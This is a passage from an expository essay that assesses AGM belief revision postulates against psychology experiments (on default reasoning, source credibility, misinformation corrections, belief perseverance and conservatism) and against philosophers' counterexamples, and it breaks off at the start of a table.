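Here A, B, C and D are the four columns of the table, from left to right. If nobody rejects the premise, C and D are both zero, so the formula divides by zero and Baker sets φ to 0. This happened with closure and success, whose premises he didn't ask about because they are trivially true. It also happened with superexpansion, because all 35 people accepted its premise.

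Baker concludes that these postulates hold for his participants but not for people in general. That gets the evidence backwards, because this test could never support a postulate, even if everyone in the world accepted both halves of it.

Only inclusion, consistency and subexpansion reached significance. Inclusion and subexpansion passed only the plain chi-squared test, which Baker calls unreliable when a cell contains fewer than five people. Consistency also passed Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, with p = 0.005. But that result depends on the two participants who rejected the premise of consistency, both of whom were among the three who rejected the conclusion. If those three were a random selection, the chance of this would be 3/35 × 2/34, or about 0.5%. The premise was that the news that Wilma D owns a car "is consistent". A person who gives low ratings to strange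 sentences would reject both the premise and the conclusion, whatever they think about consistency.

In all, there were 28 violations in 315 pairs of ratings, and 29 of the 35 people committed at most one. Baker takes this to suggest that most people reason in line with the postulates, but the low count mostly reflects how rarely his participants rejected a sentence. If we matched each person's rating of a premise with a randomly chosen participant's rating of the conclusion, we would still expect only about 32 violations.

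Baker says that the three significant results generalise to "all English-speaking human reasoners". At most, a significance test supports a claim about the population the sample came from, here Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with high approval ratings who returned for a second survey. It can't show that people would give the same answers about topics other than truck drivers and car owners. In *Predictive Modelling of Human Reasoning Using AGM Belief Revision* (2023), Baker acknowledged that using one translation per postulate was a limitation and proposed experiments in which people resolve conflicting beliefs.

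The dissertation's update survey, with 37 participants, has similar problems. A majority accepted both the premise and the conclusion of eight of the nine update postulates. The exception was again the version of extensionality, which nobody violated, but only 13 people accepted its premise. That premise included the claim that two belief bases follow from each other, although the questions described them as different and didn't give the contents of either. Another premise was that a belief base is "complete", meaning that it settles every question. 25 of the 37 participants accepted this without knowing anything about what the base contained, so a high rating evidently doesn't mean that the person understood the sentence.

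### Rules about what normally happens

Psychologists had already tested a related set of principles, known as System P, with questions that needed no technical terms. The computer scientists Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed System P in 1990 for default reasoning, which uses rules that normally hold but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". As Baker and colleagues note, logicians can translate such principles into postulates for belief revision by reading "if A, normally B" as "after learning A, the agent believes B".

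| Principle | In plain words | Main revision postulate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Left logical equivalence | Equivalent conditions normally have the same consequences. | Extensionality |
| Right weakening | If A, normally B; B logically implies C; so if A, normally C. | Closure |
| Cut | If A, normally B; if A and B, normally C; so if A, normally C. | Superexpansion |
| Or | If A, normally C; if B, normally C; so if A or B, normally C. | Superexpansion |
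| Cautious monotony | If A, normally B; if A, normally C; so if A and B, normally C. | Subexpansion |
| Rational monotony (an addition to System P) | If A, normally C; A doesn't normally rule out B; so if A and B, normally C. | Subexpansion |

Cut, for example, follows from superexpansion. Under cut, an agent that would believe B after learning A, and would believe C after learning A and B together, would also believe C after learning A alone. By superexpansion, the agent would believe C if it learned A and then added B to its beliefs. Since it already believes B after learning A, adding B changes nothing. An experiment on cut is therefore indirect evidence about superexpansion.

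In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste asked 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse 46 questions about people supposedly picked at random from a phone book. Students rated, for example, how possible it was that Simon A. is a vegetarian and enjoys bullfights, and how possible it was that he is a vegetarian and does not enjoy them. A student who rated the second as more possible counted as accepting the rule that vegetarians normally don't enjoy bullfights. A principle passed if students who accepted its premises accepted its conclusion significantly more often than not.

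This is a better test than asking whether something "follows from revising K", because the students only had to compare situations, which is what a plausibility ordering does. Anyone whose ratings all come from a single ranking automatically satisfies the principles in the table, so violations suggest that the ratings don't fit a single ranking. But the criterion applies to the group, so a principle could pass even if a sizeable minority violated it.

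According to the 2002 journal version, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference*, the answers agreed with every principle tested, except that cut failed with one of the two kinds of content. The researchers could not test left logical equivalence, the counterpart of extensionality. Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves (2005), in *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, tested 13 patterns of inference and again found support for System P, as well as for three further properties. One of these, property inheritance, means roughly that an unusual kind of thing keeps the typical features of its class unless there is reason to think otherwise.

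Pfeifer and Kleiter's *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning* (2007) interprets "if A, normally B" as a probability of B given A above one half. Suppose that 90% of the people in a club play chess and 80% are retired. At least 70% must then be both, so at least 70 of every 80 retired members (87.5%) play chess. Inferring from these two facts that retired members normally play chess is called cautious monotony. Without the figure for retired members, you could conclude nothing about them, since they could all be among the 10% who don't play. Classical logic would still let you infer "retired club members play chess" from "club members play chess", a principle called monotonicity.

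In four experiments, Pfeifer and Kleiter compared three System P rules (cautious monotony, cut and right weakening) with three classical principles that fail for default rules, including monotonicity. They concluded that people's reasoning fits System P better than classical logic.

The Cape Town team's survey of default reasoning, with 29 usable answers, fits this less well. Among the System P principles the team could score, only "or" passed in both versions, with 76% acceptance in the stories and 59% with letters. People also accepted transitivity ("if A, normally B; if B, normally C; so if A, normally C") 72% of the time in stories and 66% with letters. Transitivity isn't a principle of System P because it can lead to false conclusions. For example, penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins don't.

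### Endorsing a principle and following it

People endorse a principle if they agree with it when they consider it in general. They follow it if their changes of belief fit it, even if they have never thought about it. People can do one without the other, just as speakers can follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state.

The first Cape Town round contains hints of this, because its questions with letters come closer to asking about the principle itself. Agreement with rational monotony was 72% when the question used a story and about 7% when it used letters. For inclusion, agreement was 23% with the story and 60% with letters. But Baker and colleagues wrote the two versions as separate questions, so one badly worded question could have produced either gap.

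The Toulouse experiments are more relevant than ratings of sentences about K if AGM is meant to describe people, because they test whether people follow the postulates. People's endorsement of the postulates might matter more if AGM is meant as a standard. Da Silva Neves and colleagues discuss a 1981 argument by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen that experiments can't show people to be irrational. In Cohen's view, people have a competence for reasoning that lapses of attention and memory can hide, much as a fluent speaker sometimes produces an ungrammatical sentence. If he is right, what people accept after careful thought may be better evidence of their competence than their first answers.

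A quick rating on Mechanical Turk isn't careful thought, though. A better test would show people a case where their answer violates a principle they accepted, explain the conflict, and ask whether they would change the answer or give up the principle. Neither round of Cape Town surveys did this.

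## Studies of beliefs people already hold

In the revision experiments so far, researchers mostly presented new information as true. Outside the laboratory, new information comes from colleagues, salesmen and newspapers, and people can decline to believe it. AGM doesn't allow this, because its success postulate requires an agent to accept the new information.

### Whose word counts

Mercier and Van der Henst (2005), in *The Source of Beliefs in Conflicting and Non Conflicting Situations*, asked 96 students in Lyon to imagine a disagreement about something practical, such as the fastest route from Leeds to Birmingham. In one version, you have made the trip very often and think the route through Walfham is fastest. A salesman who is new to the area then tells you that he has made the trip several times and that the route through Thetford is faster. The other version reverses the roles, so he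 has made the trip very often and recommends Walfham, and you then make it several times and find Thetford faster.

35% of the students accepted the news when it came from the other person, but 79% accepted it when it came from their own trips. The success postulate requires everyone to accept it in both versions. Refusing the newcomer's advice is sensible, since you have driven the route more often than he has. It is harder to defend the students who trusted their own few trips over the advice of someone with more experience, though that person could have been lying. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* reports a similar preference in a political scenario. Its participants gave other people's reports much less weight, relative to direct experience, than probability theory recommends.

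The success postulate would hold if the news counted only as "he said so", but AGM theory would then not cover the step from "he said so" to "it is so", which is what people were deciding. Logicians have responded with credibility-limited revision, in which the agent accepts news only if it is credible enough.

People sometimes find a claim less convincing after hearing it from a source they distrust. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing they found claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium". The participants then imagined hearing the claim from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. On average, ratings rose by 1.84 points when the source was reliable and fell by 0.72 when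 the source was unreliable (effects of 1.31 and −0.49 standard deviations). In a repeat with 79 people from Mechanical Turk, the rise was 2.23 points and the fall was 1.73.

Screened revision leaves an agent's beliefs unchanged when the agent rejects news, so it cannot describe people who become *less* convinced of a claim because of who made it. That reaction can be reasonable, for instance if you think the speaker has a motive to mislead you. Claims also affected trust in the speaker. Another 131 people lowered their rating of a source's reliability by 1.12 points after an unexpected claim, but when the study was repeated the drop was only 0.2, which could have been chance.

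Trust also influences which old belief people give up. *Latest results*, a blog post on research into conditionals, summarises a 2012 experiment by Ann Wolf, Susann Rieger and Markus Knauff, in which different speakers supplied a rule and a fact and a third statement then contradicted them. People believed the rule less when it came from someone in a distrusted occupation, such as a used-car salesman, than when it came from a pilot or a firefighter. But the experimenters presented the contradicting statement as a fact, so the result is evidence about entrenchment, not about whether people obey the success postulate.

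Mercier and Van der Henst's next experiment bears on preservation, although it looks like another test of trust. They asked 237 students to imagine learning from a neighbour, a salesman or their own past use that a washing powder called Fenrir was effective on almost all stains. In the scenario, they then tried it on a pullover, and the stain stayed. The table shows how many stains they now thought the powder worked on.

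| Answer | Own past use | Neighbour | Salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| Many | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Few | 32% | 58% | 47% |
| Very few | 11% | 14% | 36% |

One stubborn stain is consistent with a powder that works on almost all stains, so anyone who believed the claim and obeyed preservation would have kept believing it. Most students didn't. Those who heard the claim from the salesman may never have believed it, but that doesn't explain the students who relied on their own past use, 43% of whom decided after a single failure that the powder worked on few or very few stains. However, they had only imagined using it, and people may hold on more firmly to what they have actually seen.

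### Corrections and backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported what looked like an extreme violation of the success postulate. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. This became known as the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it with more than 10,100 participants on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics where it should have appeared. They found no correction that backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side.

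People can move towards a fact without coming to believe it, and researchers disagree about how far people move. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin combined the results of experiments that tried to debunk false claims about science, such as claims about vaccines and climate change. In the corrected version of their paper, which covers 75 studies, the average effect was d = 0.11, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two averages. An effect that small could be due to chance, and they concluded that the attempts were, on average, unsuccessful.

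Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, both objected that this figure averages how much a correction lowers belief with how much of the misinformation's effect remains afterward. Suppose your belief in a claim is 30 out of 100, rises to 70 when you read misinformation, and falls to 50 when you read a correction. The correction removed 20 points of the misinformation's effect and left 20. If you count the first as +20 and the second as −20, the average is zero, although the correction undid half the damage.

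Simmons separated the two measures and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39 in the other direction. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) put the correction effect at 0.39 and say they never suggested that corrections do nothing. They defend combining the measures partly because each seems to suffer from selective publication. Studies that found weak correction appear to be missing from the literature, as do studies that found little persistence. If they are right, both separate averages are probably too high. Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages, because the studies differ too much. Still, it is fairly clear that corrections work, but not completely.

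In AGM theory, a person either believes the news or does not. Someone who goes from 70 to 50 may have stopped believing the claim without coming to believe that it is false. That would be a contraction, but the success postulate requires a revision, as with Bonanno's detective.

Corrections also wear off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the delay after a correction, in which simple reminders made the correction's effect last significantly longer. An AGM agent doesn't forget, so in the theory a person who rejects a correction looks the same as one who accepted it last month and has since forgotten it.

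### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Sometimes people accept that the evidence for a belief was worthless and keep the belief anyway, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates the unfamiliar task of telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the results in advance and at random. Those who had been told they did well still thought better of their ability than those who had been told they did badly. Observers who had watched the test and the explanation made the same mistake about the person they watched, so vanity wasn't the only cause.

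This experiment has an advantage over the studies of corrections, because we know how the answers should have come out. The experimenters assigned success and failure at random, so once the participants knew the scores meant nothing, the two groups should have rated themselves equally on average.

AGM contraction nevertheless allows what the students did. "I am good at this" doesn't imply "I scored well", so an agent can give up the belief about the score and keep the one about ability. With a belief base, an agent must give up both if the score was its only reason for the belief about ability. Elio and Pelletier's students mostly did the same, dropping a conclusion that had lost its support.

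Perhaps the difference is that people who hear that they have a talent start to explain it. A student might remember that friends always come to her for advice, and she still has that memory when the score turns out to be fake. Her belief base then contains a second reason, which she would never have looked for without the false score. Ross and colleagues found that the false beliefs generally disappeared when the experimenters also described the process of perseverance. This fits the explanation, since the description warns people about the reasons they found for themselves as well as about the score.

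*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports a well-known experiment in which American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet where the fire may have started. A later message said that the closet had been empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but those who had read the false report referred to it much more often when they explained the fire (d = 1.52). Researchers have since adapted this design for language models.

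Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French-speaking adults. For each of six questions, such as where the explosions probably happened, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the false report. On average, those who had read the report gave the answers that fitted it 21.7 of the 60 points, and the control group gave them 15.8. Dividing the points evenly would have given them 15. The effect (d = 0.69) was less than half the size of the original, and because the sample was so small, its true size could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

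An earlier attempt, by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers in 2019, found no difference between the groups. Their control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had in fact been empty, so both groups had read about paint and gas. If that is why the difference vanished, the original result may have less to do with failing to give up a belief than with having a cause suggested. Laurent and colleagues suggest instead that people may have absorbed the correction better in the 2019 study because they had to spend at least ten seconds on each message.

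Across studies, misinformation has a small remaining influence after it is corrected. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, which only just reached statistical significance. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse when that source had been credible, when people had seen the false claim several times, or when the correction came late.

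A false claim's influence also depends on its role in the story. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert reported that discredited information kept its influence when it supplied a cause but not when the story mentioned it in passing. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests a related reason why experiments on false accusations give mixed results. Those experiments tend to describe a person with a list of unrelated actions, so the accusation doesn't connect with anything else. Both points fit the explanatory hypothesis. Once readers learn that the closet was empty, those who want to explain the explosions have only the discredited explanation. Laurent and colleagues recommend giving people another explanation, such as arson.

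Some people may not believe the retraction. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) gave 53 Australian students news stories in which somebody denied an earlier claim, such as that a mining company had polluted a river. They scored how much each student relied on the claim, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.31 without a denial, still above 5 when an untrustworthy source denied the claim, such as a person with an interest in the matter, and about 4.4 when a trustworthy source did. The source's expertise made no difference, although *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that both expertise and integrity made people believe a correction more.

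In a second experiment, with 68 students, even trustworthy denials failed to reduce reliance on the claim. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating the credibility of every message made the students sceptical in general. But the 23 students who gave a trustworthy denial the highest possible rating still averaged 4.83 on reliance, compared with 3.13 for students who had never read the claim. Disbelief in the denial can't easily explain their reliance. They seem to have accepted that the claim was false and then reasoned as if it were true, which no agent with a consistent, logically closed belief set would do.

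The wording of a retraction can leave room for doubt, though. In a typical story from *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a company is accused of dumping toxic chemicals, and the retraction says that there was no evidence against it and that it complied with all standards. A lack of evidence is a reason to stop believing the accusation, but not to believe it is false, and a company that complies with every standard can still release something that kills fish.

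### How far people should move

Researchers who study corrections don't know how sure each person was beforehand or how much they trusted the person correcting them, and the right revision depends on both. Suppose you are 95% sure of a claim and think a correction like this one is four times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating on evidence, your odds fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so you should still be 83% sure. Someone who started at 60% and trusted the correction equally should end up at 27%. In a survey that recorded only whether people agreed with the claim, you would look stubborn and the other person open-minded, although you had both followed Bayes' rule exactly.

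Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how much a correction moved people on average but not whether they moved too little. To find that out, an experimenter has to supply the starting beliefs. The psychologist Ward Edwards described the best-known way of doing that in 1968.

An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick a bag and draws twelve chips from it, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

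Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the mostly blue one, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1, that the bag is the mostly red one. That is a probability of 97%, but most people say between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% would be about right if there were only 1.3 more red chips than blue, instead of four. Edwards called this tendency to revise too little conservatism, and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

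The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler reported in 2025 that people revise their beliefs too little when evidence is strong and too much when it is weak, both in abstract experiments like this one and in betting and financial markets. The students who lost faith in the washing powder after one stain may have overreacted to weak evidence in this way.

Conservatism violates the rules of probability but not the AGM postulates, which don't involve degrees of belief. It can even bring people closer to satisfying the postulates. Suppose a person believes whatever they are at least 85% sure of, and is 90% sure the bag is mostly red. They draw one blue chip. By Bayes' rule they should now be 79% sure, so they should drop the belief. But dropping it violates preservation, because a blue chip is consistent with the bag being mostly red. A person as conservative as the one who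 answered 75% would fall only to 87%, keep the belief and obey the postulate. So a study showing that people obey preservation wouldn't necessarily show that they reason well.

### The order in which news arrives

If you draw a red chip and a blue one, in either order, Bayes' rule returns you to your original belief. People's beliefs often don't return to where they started. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of this, in which a piece of evidence for a claim closes some fraction of the gap between your present belief and certainty, and a piece of evidence against it removes some fraction of your present belief.

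Say you start at 50% and each item moves you half the remaining distance towards 0% or 100%. Good news followed by bad takes you to 75% and then 37.5%, while bad news followed by good takes you to 25% and then 62.5%. The later item counts for more because the earlier one has already moved your belief away from the middle. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this pattern, called recency, when people give a judgement after every item. They expected the first item to count for more, a pattern called primacy, when people hear a few simple items and judge only at the end.

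When two pieces of news are consistent with each other and with the old beliefs, AGM theory agrees with Bayes' rule that their order makes no difference, because the agent simply adds both. When they contradict each other, AGM's success postulate requires the agent to believe whichever it heard last, which is an extreme form of recency. A Bayesian who trusts two conflicting witnesses equally would let their reports cancel out, so even a perfect reasoner can look wrong by AGM's standard.

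The eight AGM postulates place few other constraints on repeated revision. In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four more postulates, which treat each revision as a change to the whole plausibility ordering. In the table, the agent learns p first and q second.

| Condition | What the postulate requires |
|---|---|
| q implies p | The agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q. |
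| q contradicts p | The agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q. |
| Learning only q would make the agent believe p | The agent still believes p after learning p and then q. |
| Learning only q would not make the agent reject p | The agent doesn't reject p after learning p and then q. |

Learning p must not change how the situations in which p is true are ranked against each other, or how those in which p is false are ranked against each other. It may only move the situations in which p is true up relative to those in which it is false.

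In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment, one group learned that a closet contained paint and gas and then that it was empty, while the control group learned only that it was empty. This is almost exactly the situation covered by Darwiche and Pearl's postulate for contradictory news, which requires both groups to end up with the same beliefs about the fire. They didn't.

The postulate is not always a good standard. If a friend tells you that a drink contains sugar and caffeine, and later corrects herself and says that it has no sugar, the postulate requires you to believe only what you would have believed if you had heard just "no sugar". You would therefore have to stop believing that the drink contains caffeine. Most people would still believe that it does, and they would be right to, since nobody has withdrawn that claim. The same reasoning does not justify the people who read about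 the warehouse, because the correction withdrew both the paint and the gas.

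## Philosophers' counterexamples to the postulates

Philosophers argue against theories of belief revision with cases like the friend who corrects herself about the sugar but not the caffeine, where the reasonable response seems to break a postulate. Experiments can show that people break a postulate, but we need cases like this to judge whether the people are unreasonable or the postulate is wrong.

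### Success and the unreliable witness

*Belief Revision and Epistemology* (Pollock and Gillies, 2000) gives a counterexample to the success postulate. Jones says that Smith is a liar, and Smith says that Jones is. You trust them equally, so you form no opinion about who is lying. Then Smith says that it is raining. The postulate requires you to believe that it is raining, but taking Smith's word for it would be rash.

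As with the salesman's advice about the route, defenders can reply that you learn only that Smith *says* it is raining. Whether you also believe him depends on your plausibility ordering, which may rank the situations in which he is lying as high as those in which he isn't. The same reply applies to another of Pollock and Gillies's examples, in which someone sees pink elephants and knows that he is hallucinating, because he learns only that there seem to be elephants.

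Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, asks how far this reply should go. If the news is only that Smith says it is raining, why not say it is only that he uttered certain words? News described in this way almost never contradicts earlier news, because Smith can say that it is raining and Jones can say that it isn't. A theory of how to handle contradictory news would then rarely apply.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, give up success instead. Their agent has a set C of credible sentences and revises only by those:

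K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K if it isn't.

One way to choose C is to draw a boundary around Grove's spheres and count a sentence as credible if it is true in some situation inside. Whatever follows from a credible sentence is then credible too. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, drop this condition. Suppose you hear that a friend's five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, and you don't believe it. If you also hear that the king visited a local school, you may well accept both claims. The two claims together are then credible, although the lunch claim, which follows from them, is not credible by itself. Their operators can describe people who reject a bare claim but accept it once it comes with an explanation.

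Like screened revision, though, credibility-limited revision can't describe people who find a claim less convincing after hearing it from a source they distrust.

### Recovery and Cleopatra's son

Recovery often seems right. *Belief Change* (Fermé and Hansson, 2018) gives an example in which you believe you have your latchkey, become unsure when you don't feel it in your usual pocket, then find it half a second later. You regain all the beliefs you had held because you had the key.

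Hansson's best-known counterexample is about Cleopatra. Suppose you believe that she had a son, and therefore that she had a child. Then you learn that the book you relied on was a novel, so you stop believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Under recovery, you must now believe again that she had a son, even though the source didn't mention a son and the child could have been a daughter.

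The belief that she had a son comes back because AGM contraction keeps the conditional c → s, "if she had a child, she had a son", just as it kept "if it gives energy, it contains sugar" in the drink example. But you believed the conditional only because you believed she had a son.

Belief bases handle both examples correctly. As with Ana's belief about the sugar, dropping s from your base and then adding c doesn't bring s back. In the latchkey example, the belief you add back is the same one you dropped, so everything you had inferred from it returns. Hansson (1992, *In defense of base contraction*) considers the ability to handle repeated changes like these the most important advantage of belief bases.

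David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, replied in 1997 that the counterexamples rely on the reasons for each belief, which a belief set doesn't contain. An agent with only a belief set would have nothing to mark the conditional about Cleopatra as unsupported. That may justify recovery for such an agent, but it doesn't make recovery a good standard for people, who often remember why they believed something.

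### Preservation and the late parcel

A wall looks red, so you believe that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. A red wall also looks red in red light, so the news doesn't contradict your belief, but it removes your reason for holding that belief. Pollock calls such news an undercutting defeater. If you stop believing that the wall is red, you seem to violate preservation.

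A defender can answer that you had assumed the lighting was normal. If so, the news did contradict one of your beliefs, and preservation doesn't apply. This answer works more often than you might expect. In one of Pollock and Gillies's examples, 95% of people with spotted fingers have a certain disease, but only 5% of those with spotted fingers and no fever have it. You believe Boris has the disease because of his spots, learn that he has no fever, and change your mind. But these figures imply that at least 94.7% of people with spotted fingers have a fever, because otherwise more than 5% of them would not have the disease. So if you believe whatever you are at least 90% sure of, you already believed Boris had a fever.

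The answer doesn't work in every case. It doesn't help with the blue poker chip, for instance, or with the following example. Suppose again that you believe whatever you are at least 90% sure of, and you are expecting a parcel. You know how the last 100 deliveries went:

| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| No snow | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

You are 90% sure that the parcel will be on time, so you believe it. You are only 75% sure that it isn't snowing, so you have no belief about that. Now you look outside and see snow. This contradicts nothing you believe, so preservation requires you to go on believing that the parcel will be on time. But only 15 of the 25 parcels sent in snow were on time, so you should now be 60% sure, and you no longer believe it.

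The view that belief is a high enough degree of confidence is called the Lockean thesis. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, worked out when it conflicts with preservation. They assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and that it updates by Bayes' rule. Let t be the threshold for belief and a the probability that it snows and the parcel is on time. A violation requires two things:

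1. Snow must be consistent with your beliefs, so you can't already believe "if it snows, the parcel will be late". That sentence is false only if it snows and the parcel is on time, so its probability is 1 − a. Therefore 1 − a < t.
2. You must lose your belief when you learn of the snow, so a divided by the probability of snow must be below t. The probability of snow must also be below t. If you already believed in the snow, you would also have believed "snow and on time", and the belief would have survived. Therefore a < t².

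Together these give 1 − t < a < t², which is possible only if t is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. There is also no conflict at a threshold of exactly 1, because Bayes' rule never makes an agent less than certain of something it was certain of. So preservation can fail only at thresholds between 0.618 and 1, and most ordinary beliefs probably fall in that range.

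Shear and Fitelson also derive the threshold from the values of true and false beliefs. If a true belief gains r and a false one loses w, the expected value of believing something is zero or more when its probability is at least w/(r + w). A threshold of 0.9 suits someone for whom a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good. After the snow, the expected value to that person of believing that the parcel will be on time is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. Shear and Fitelson conclude that AGM revision carries a greater risk of false beliefs than threshold revision does.

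Defenders of preservation have a good reason to reject the Lockean thesis, which can leave your beliefs inconsistent or not closed under logical consequence. If it had snowed on only 20 of the 100 days, with the parcel on time on 10 of them and late on the other 10, you would be 90% sure that the parcel will be on time and 90% sure that "snow and on time" is false. Together these imply that it isn't snowing, but you would be only 80% sure of that, so your beliefs wouldn't be closed. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, you would believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win.

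But this defect doesn't explain why preservation fails in the original parcel example, where your beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after you see the snow. Preservation can also fail without probabilities. Spohn (2014), in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, defends the AGM postulates with ranking theory, which gives each situation a whole number for how firmly the agent disbelieves it. He allows that belief may require more than the minimum firmness. Suppose you believe something only if its negation has a rank above 2. Let "no snow, on time" have rank 0, "snow, on time" rank 2 and "snow, late" rank 3. You believe that the parcel will be on time and have no belief about the snow. When you learn of the snow, you subtract 2 from the ranks of both snowy situations, which leaves "late" at 1. You no longer believe that the parcel will be on time, even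 though beliefs are always closed in ranking theory.

Lin gives a counterexample without numbers, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. You believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. You learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so you suspend judgement about both but still believe that Satie was French. Then you learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. Preservation requires you to conclude that all three were French. Lin's agent thinks that they may all have been Italian. The agent doesn't rank "all French" above "all Italian", because she would have been wrong about Verdi in the first case and about Bizet and Satie in the second, but AGM requires her to be able to compare any two situations. This is less convincing than the parcel example, since being wrong about one composer is a smaller error than being wrong about two.

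### Beliefs that lose their support

Suppose you believe that a museum opens on Mondays only because its website says so, and then you learn that nobody has updated the site for ten years. Nothing contradicts your belief, but you no longer have a reason for it. Doyle's truth maintenance systems would withdraw the belief. Gärdenfors, by contrast, defended the view that you may keep a belief as long as it fits with your other beliefs, even if you can't say what supports it.

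In 1986 Harman gave a strong argument for Gärdenfors's side of this dispute. Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but couldn't say who told them. If they had to give up every belief whose source they had forgotten, they would have very few left. Harman proposed that people should drop a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they can't remember those reasons.

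Harman's rule fits much of the evidence. Elio and Pelletier's students, who could see all the premises, usually dropped a conclusion that had lost its support, as people do in the domino studies. Ross and colleagues' students, who kept believing in their talent, broke the rule only if they realised that the fake score was their only reason for the belief. Harman took such results as a sign that people don't keep track of their reasons. AGM theory permits either dropping or keeping a belief that has lost its support, so it can't settle the dispute.

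### Pollock's objection to postulates

Pollock and Gillies think that the method of stating postulates is wrong, because a belief set leaves out most of what matters. In the quarrel between Smith and Jones, you don't believe that Smith is a liar, yet the unresolved accusation stops you from believing him about the rain. On their theory, an agent's state is a graph that records what the agent has perceived, the conclusions it has drawn, and which conclusions count against which inferences. To revise, the agent adds an entire argument, starting from perception, and works out again which conclusions stand. Pollock implemented this theory in a computer program called OSCAR. They conclude that nearly all the AGM postulates are false. They keep a version of preservation, in which new information removes none of your beliefs if it gives you no new grounds for objecting to an inference you have made.

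Some of the philosophers' criticisms go too far. They object that people with the same beliefs but stronger or weaker reasons should respond differently to the same evidence, but AGM allows this, because people with the same belief set can have different plausibility orderings. They also imply that inclusion is false, since someone who learns that Boris has spotted fingers may conclude that he is ill, which doesn't follow logically from the spots alone. But anyone who is 95% sure that a person with such spots is ill must be at least 95% sure of "Boris has no spots, or he is ill". Someone who already believes that sentence can deduce that Boris is ill after learning about the spots. Shear and Fitelson use this argument to prove that threshold revision always satisfies inclusion. It also always satisfies success and extensionality.

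The harder objection is that the right change in belief depends on *how* you learn something. You might learn about the snow by looking out of the window, or from a message in which the courier apologises for delays. A defender would say that you learned more from the message than that it was snowing, and Lin defines the news as everything the agent learns at that moment. But then a theory that represents the news as a single sentence works only if somebody has already put everything relevant into that sentence.

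### Is the person irrational?

Camargo's defence, that anyone who breaks a postulate is irrational, would cover these counterexamples too. Lin notes that most theories of belief revision make claims only about perfectly rational agents, and gives an example to explain why. You once believed A, learned an unrelated fact, and for no good reason switched to believing that A is false. Now you learn another unrelated fact and remember your mistake. It is sensible to go back to believing A, but doing so violates preservation again, because you give up a belief that the new fact doesn't contradict.

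A perfectly rational agent would never be in this position, so the example doesn't refute preservation as an ideal. But it does mean that someone can violate preservation without being irrational at the time. Lin says theorists still need to explain what the ideal implies for ordinary people.

Spohn's defence is more careful than Camargo's. He argues that speakers often convey more than their words mean, so it is too early to draw conclusions about the principles of belief change from examples. This is a good reason to be cautious about the quarrel between Smith and Jones, but it hardly applies to the parcel example, where nobody says anything and the conclusion follows from arithmetic.

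### Which departures look like errors

| Postulate | A reasonable departure | A departure that looks like an error |
|---|---|---|
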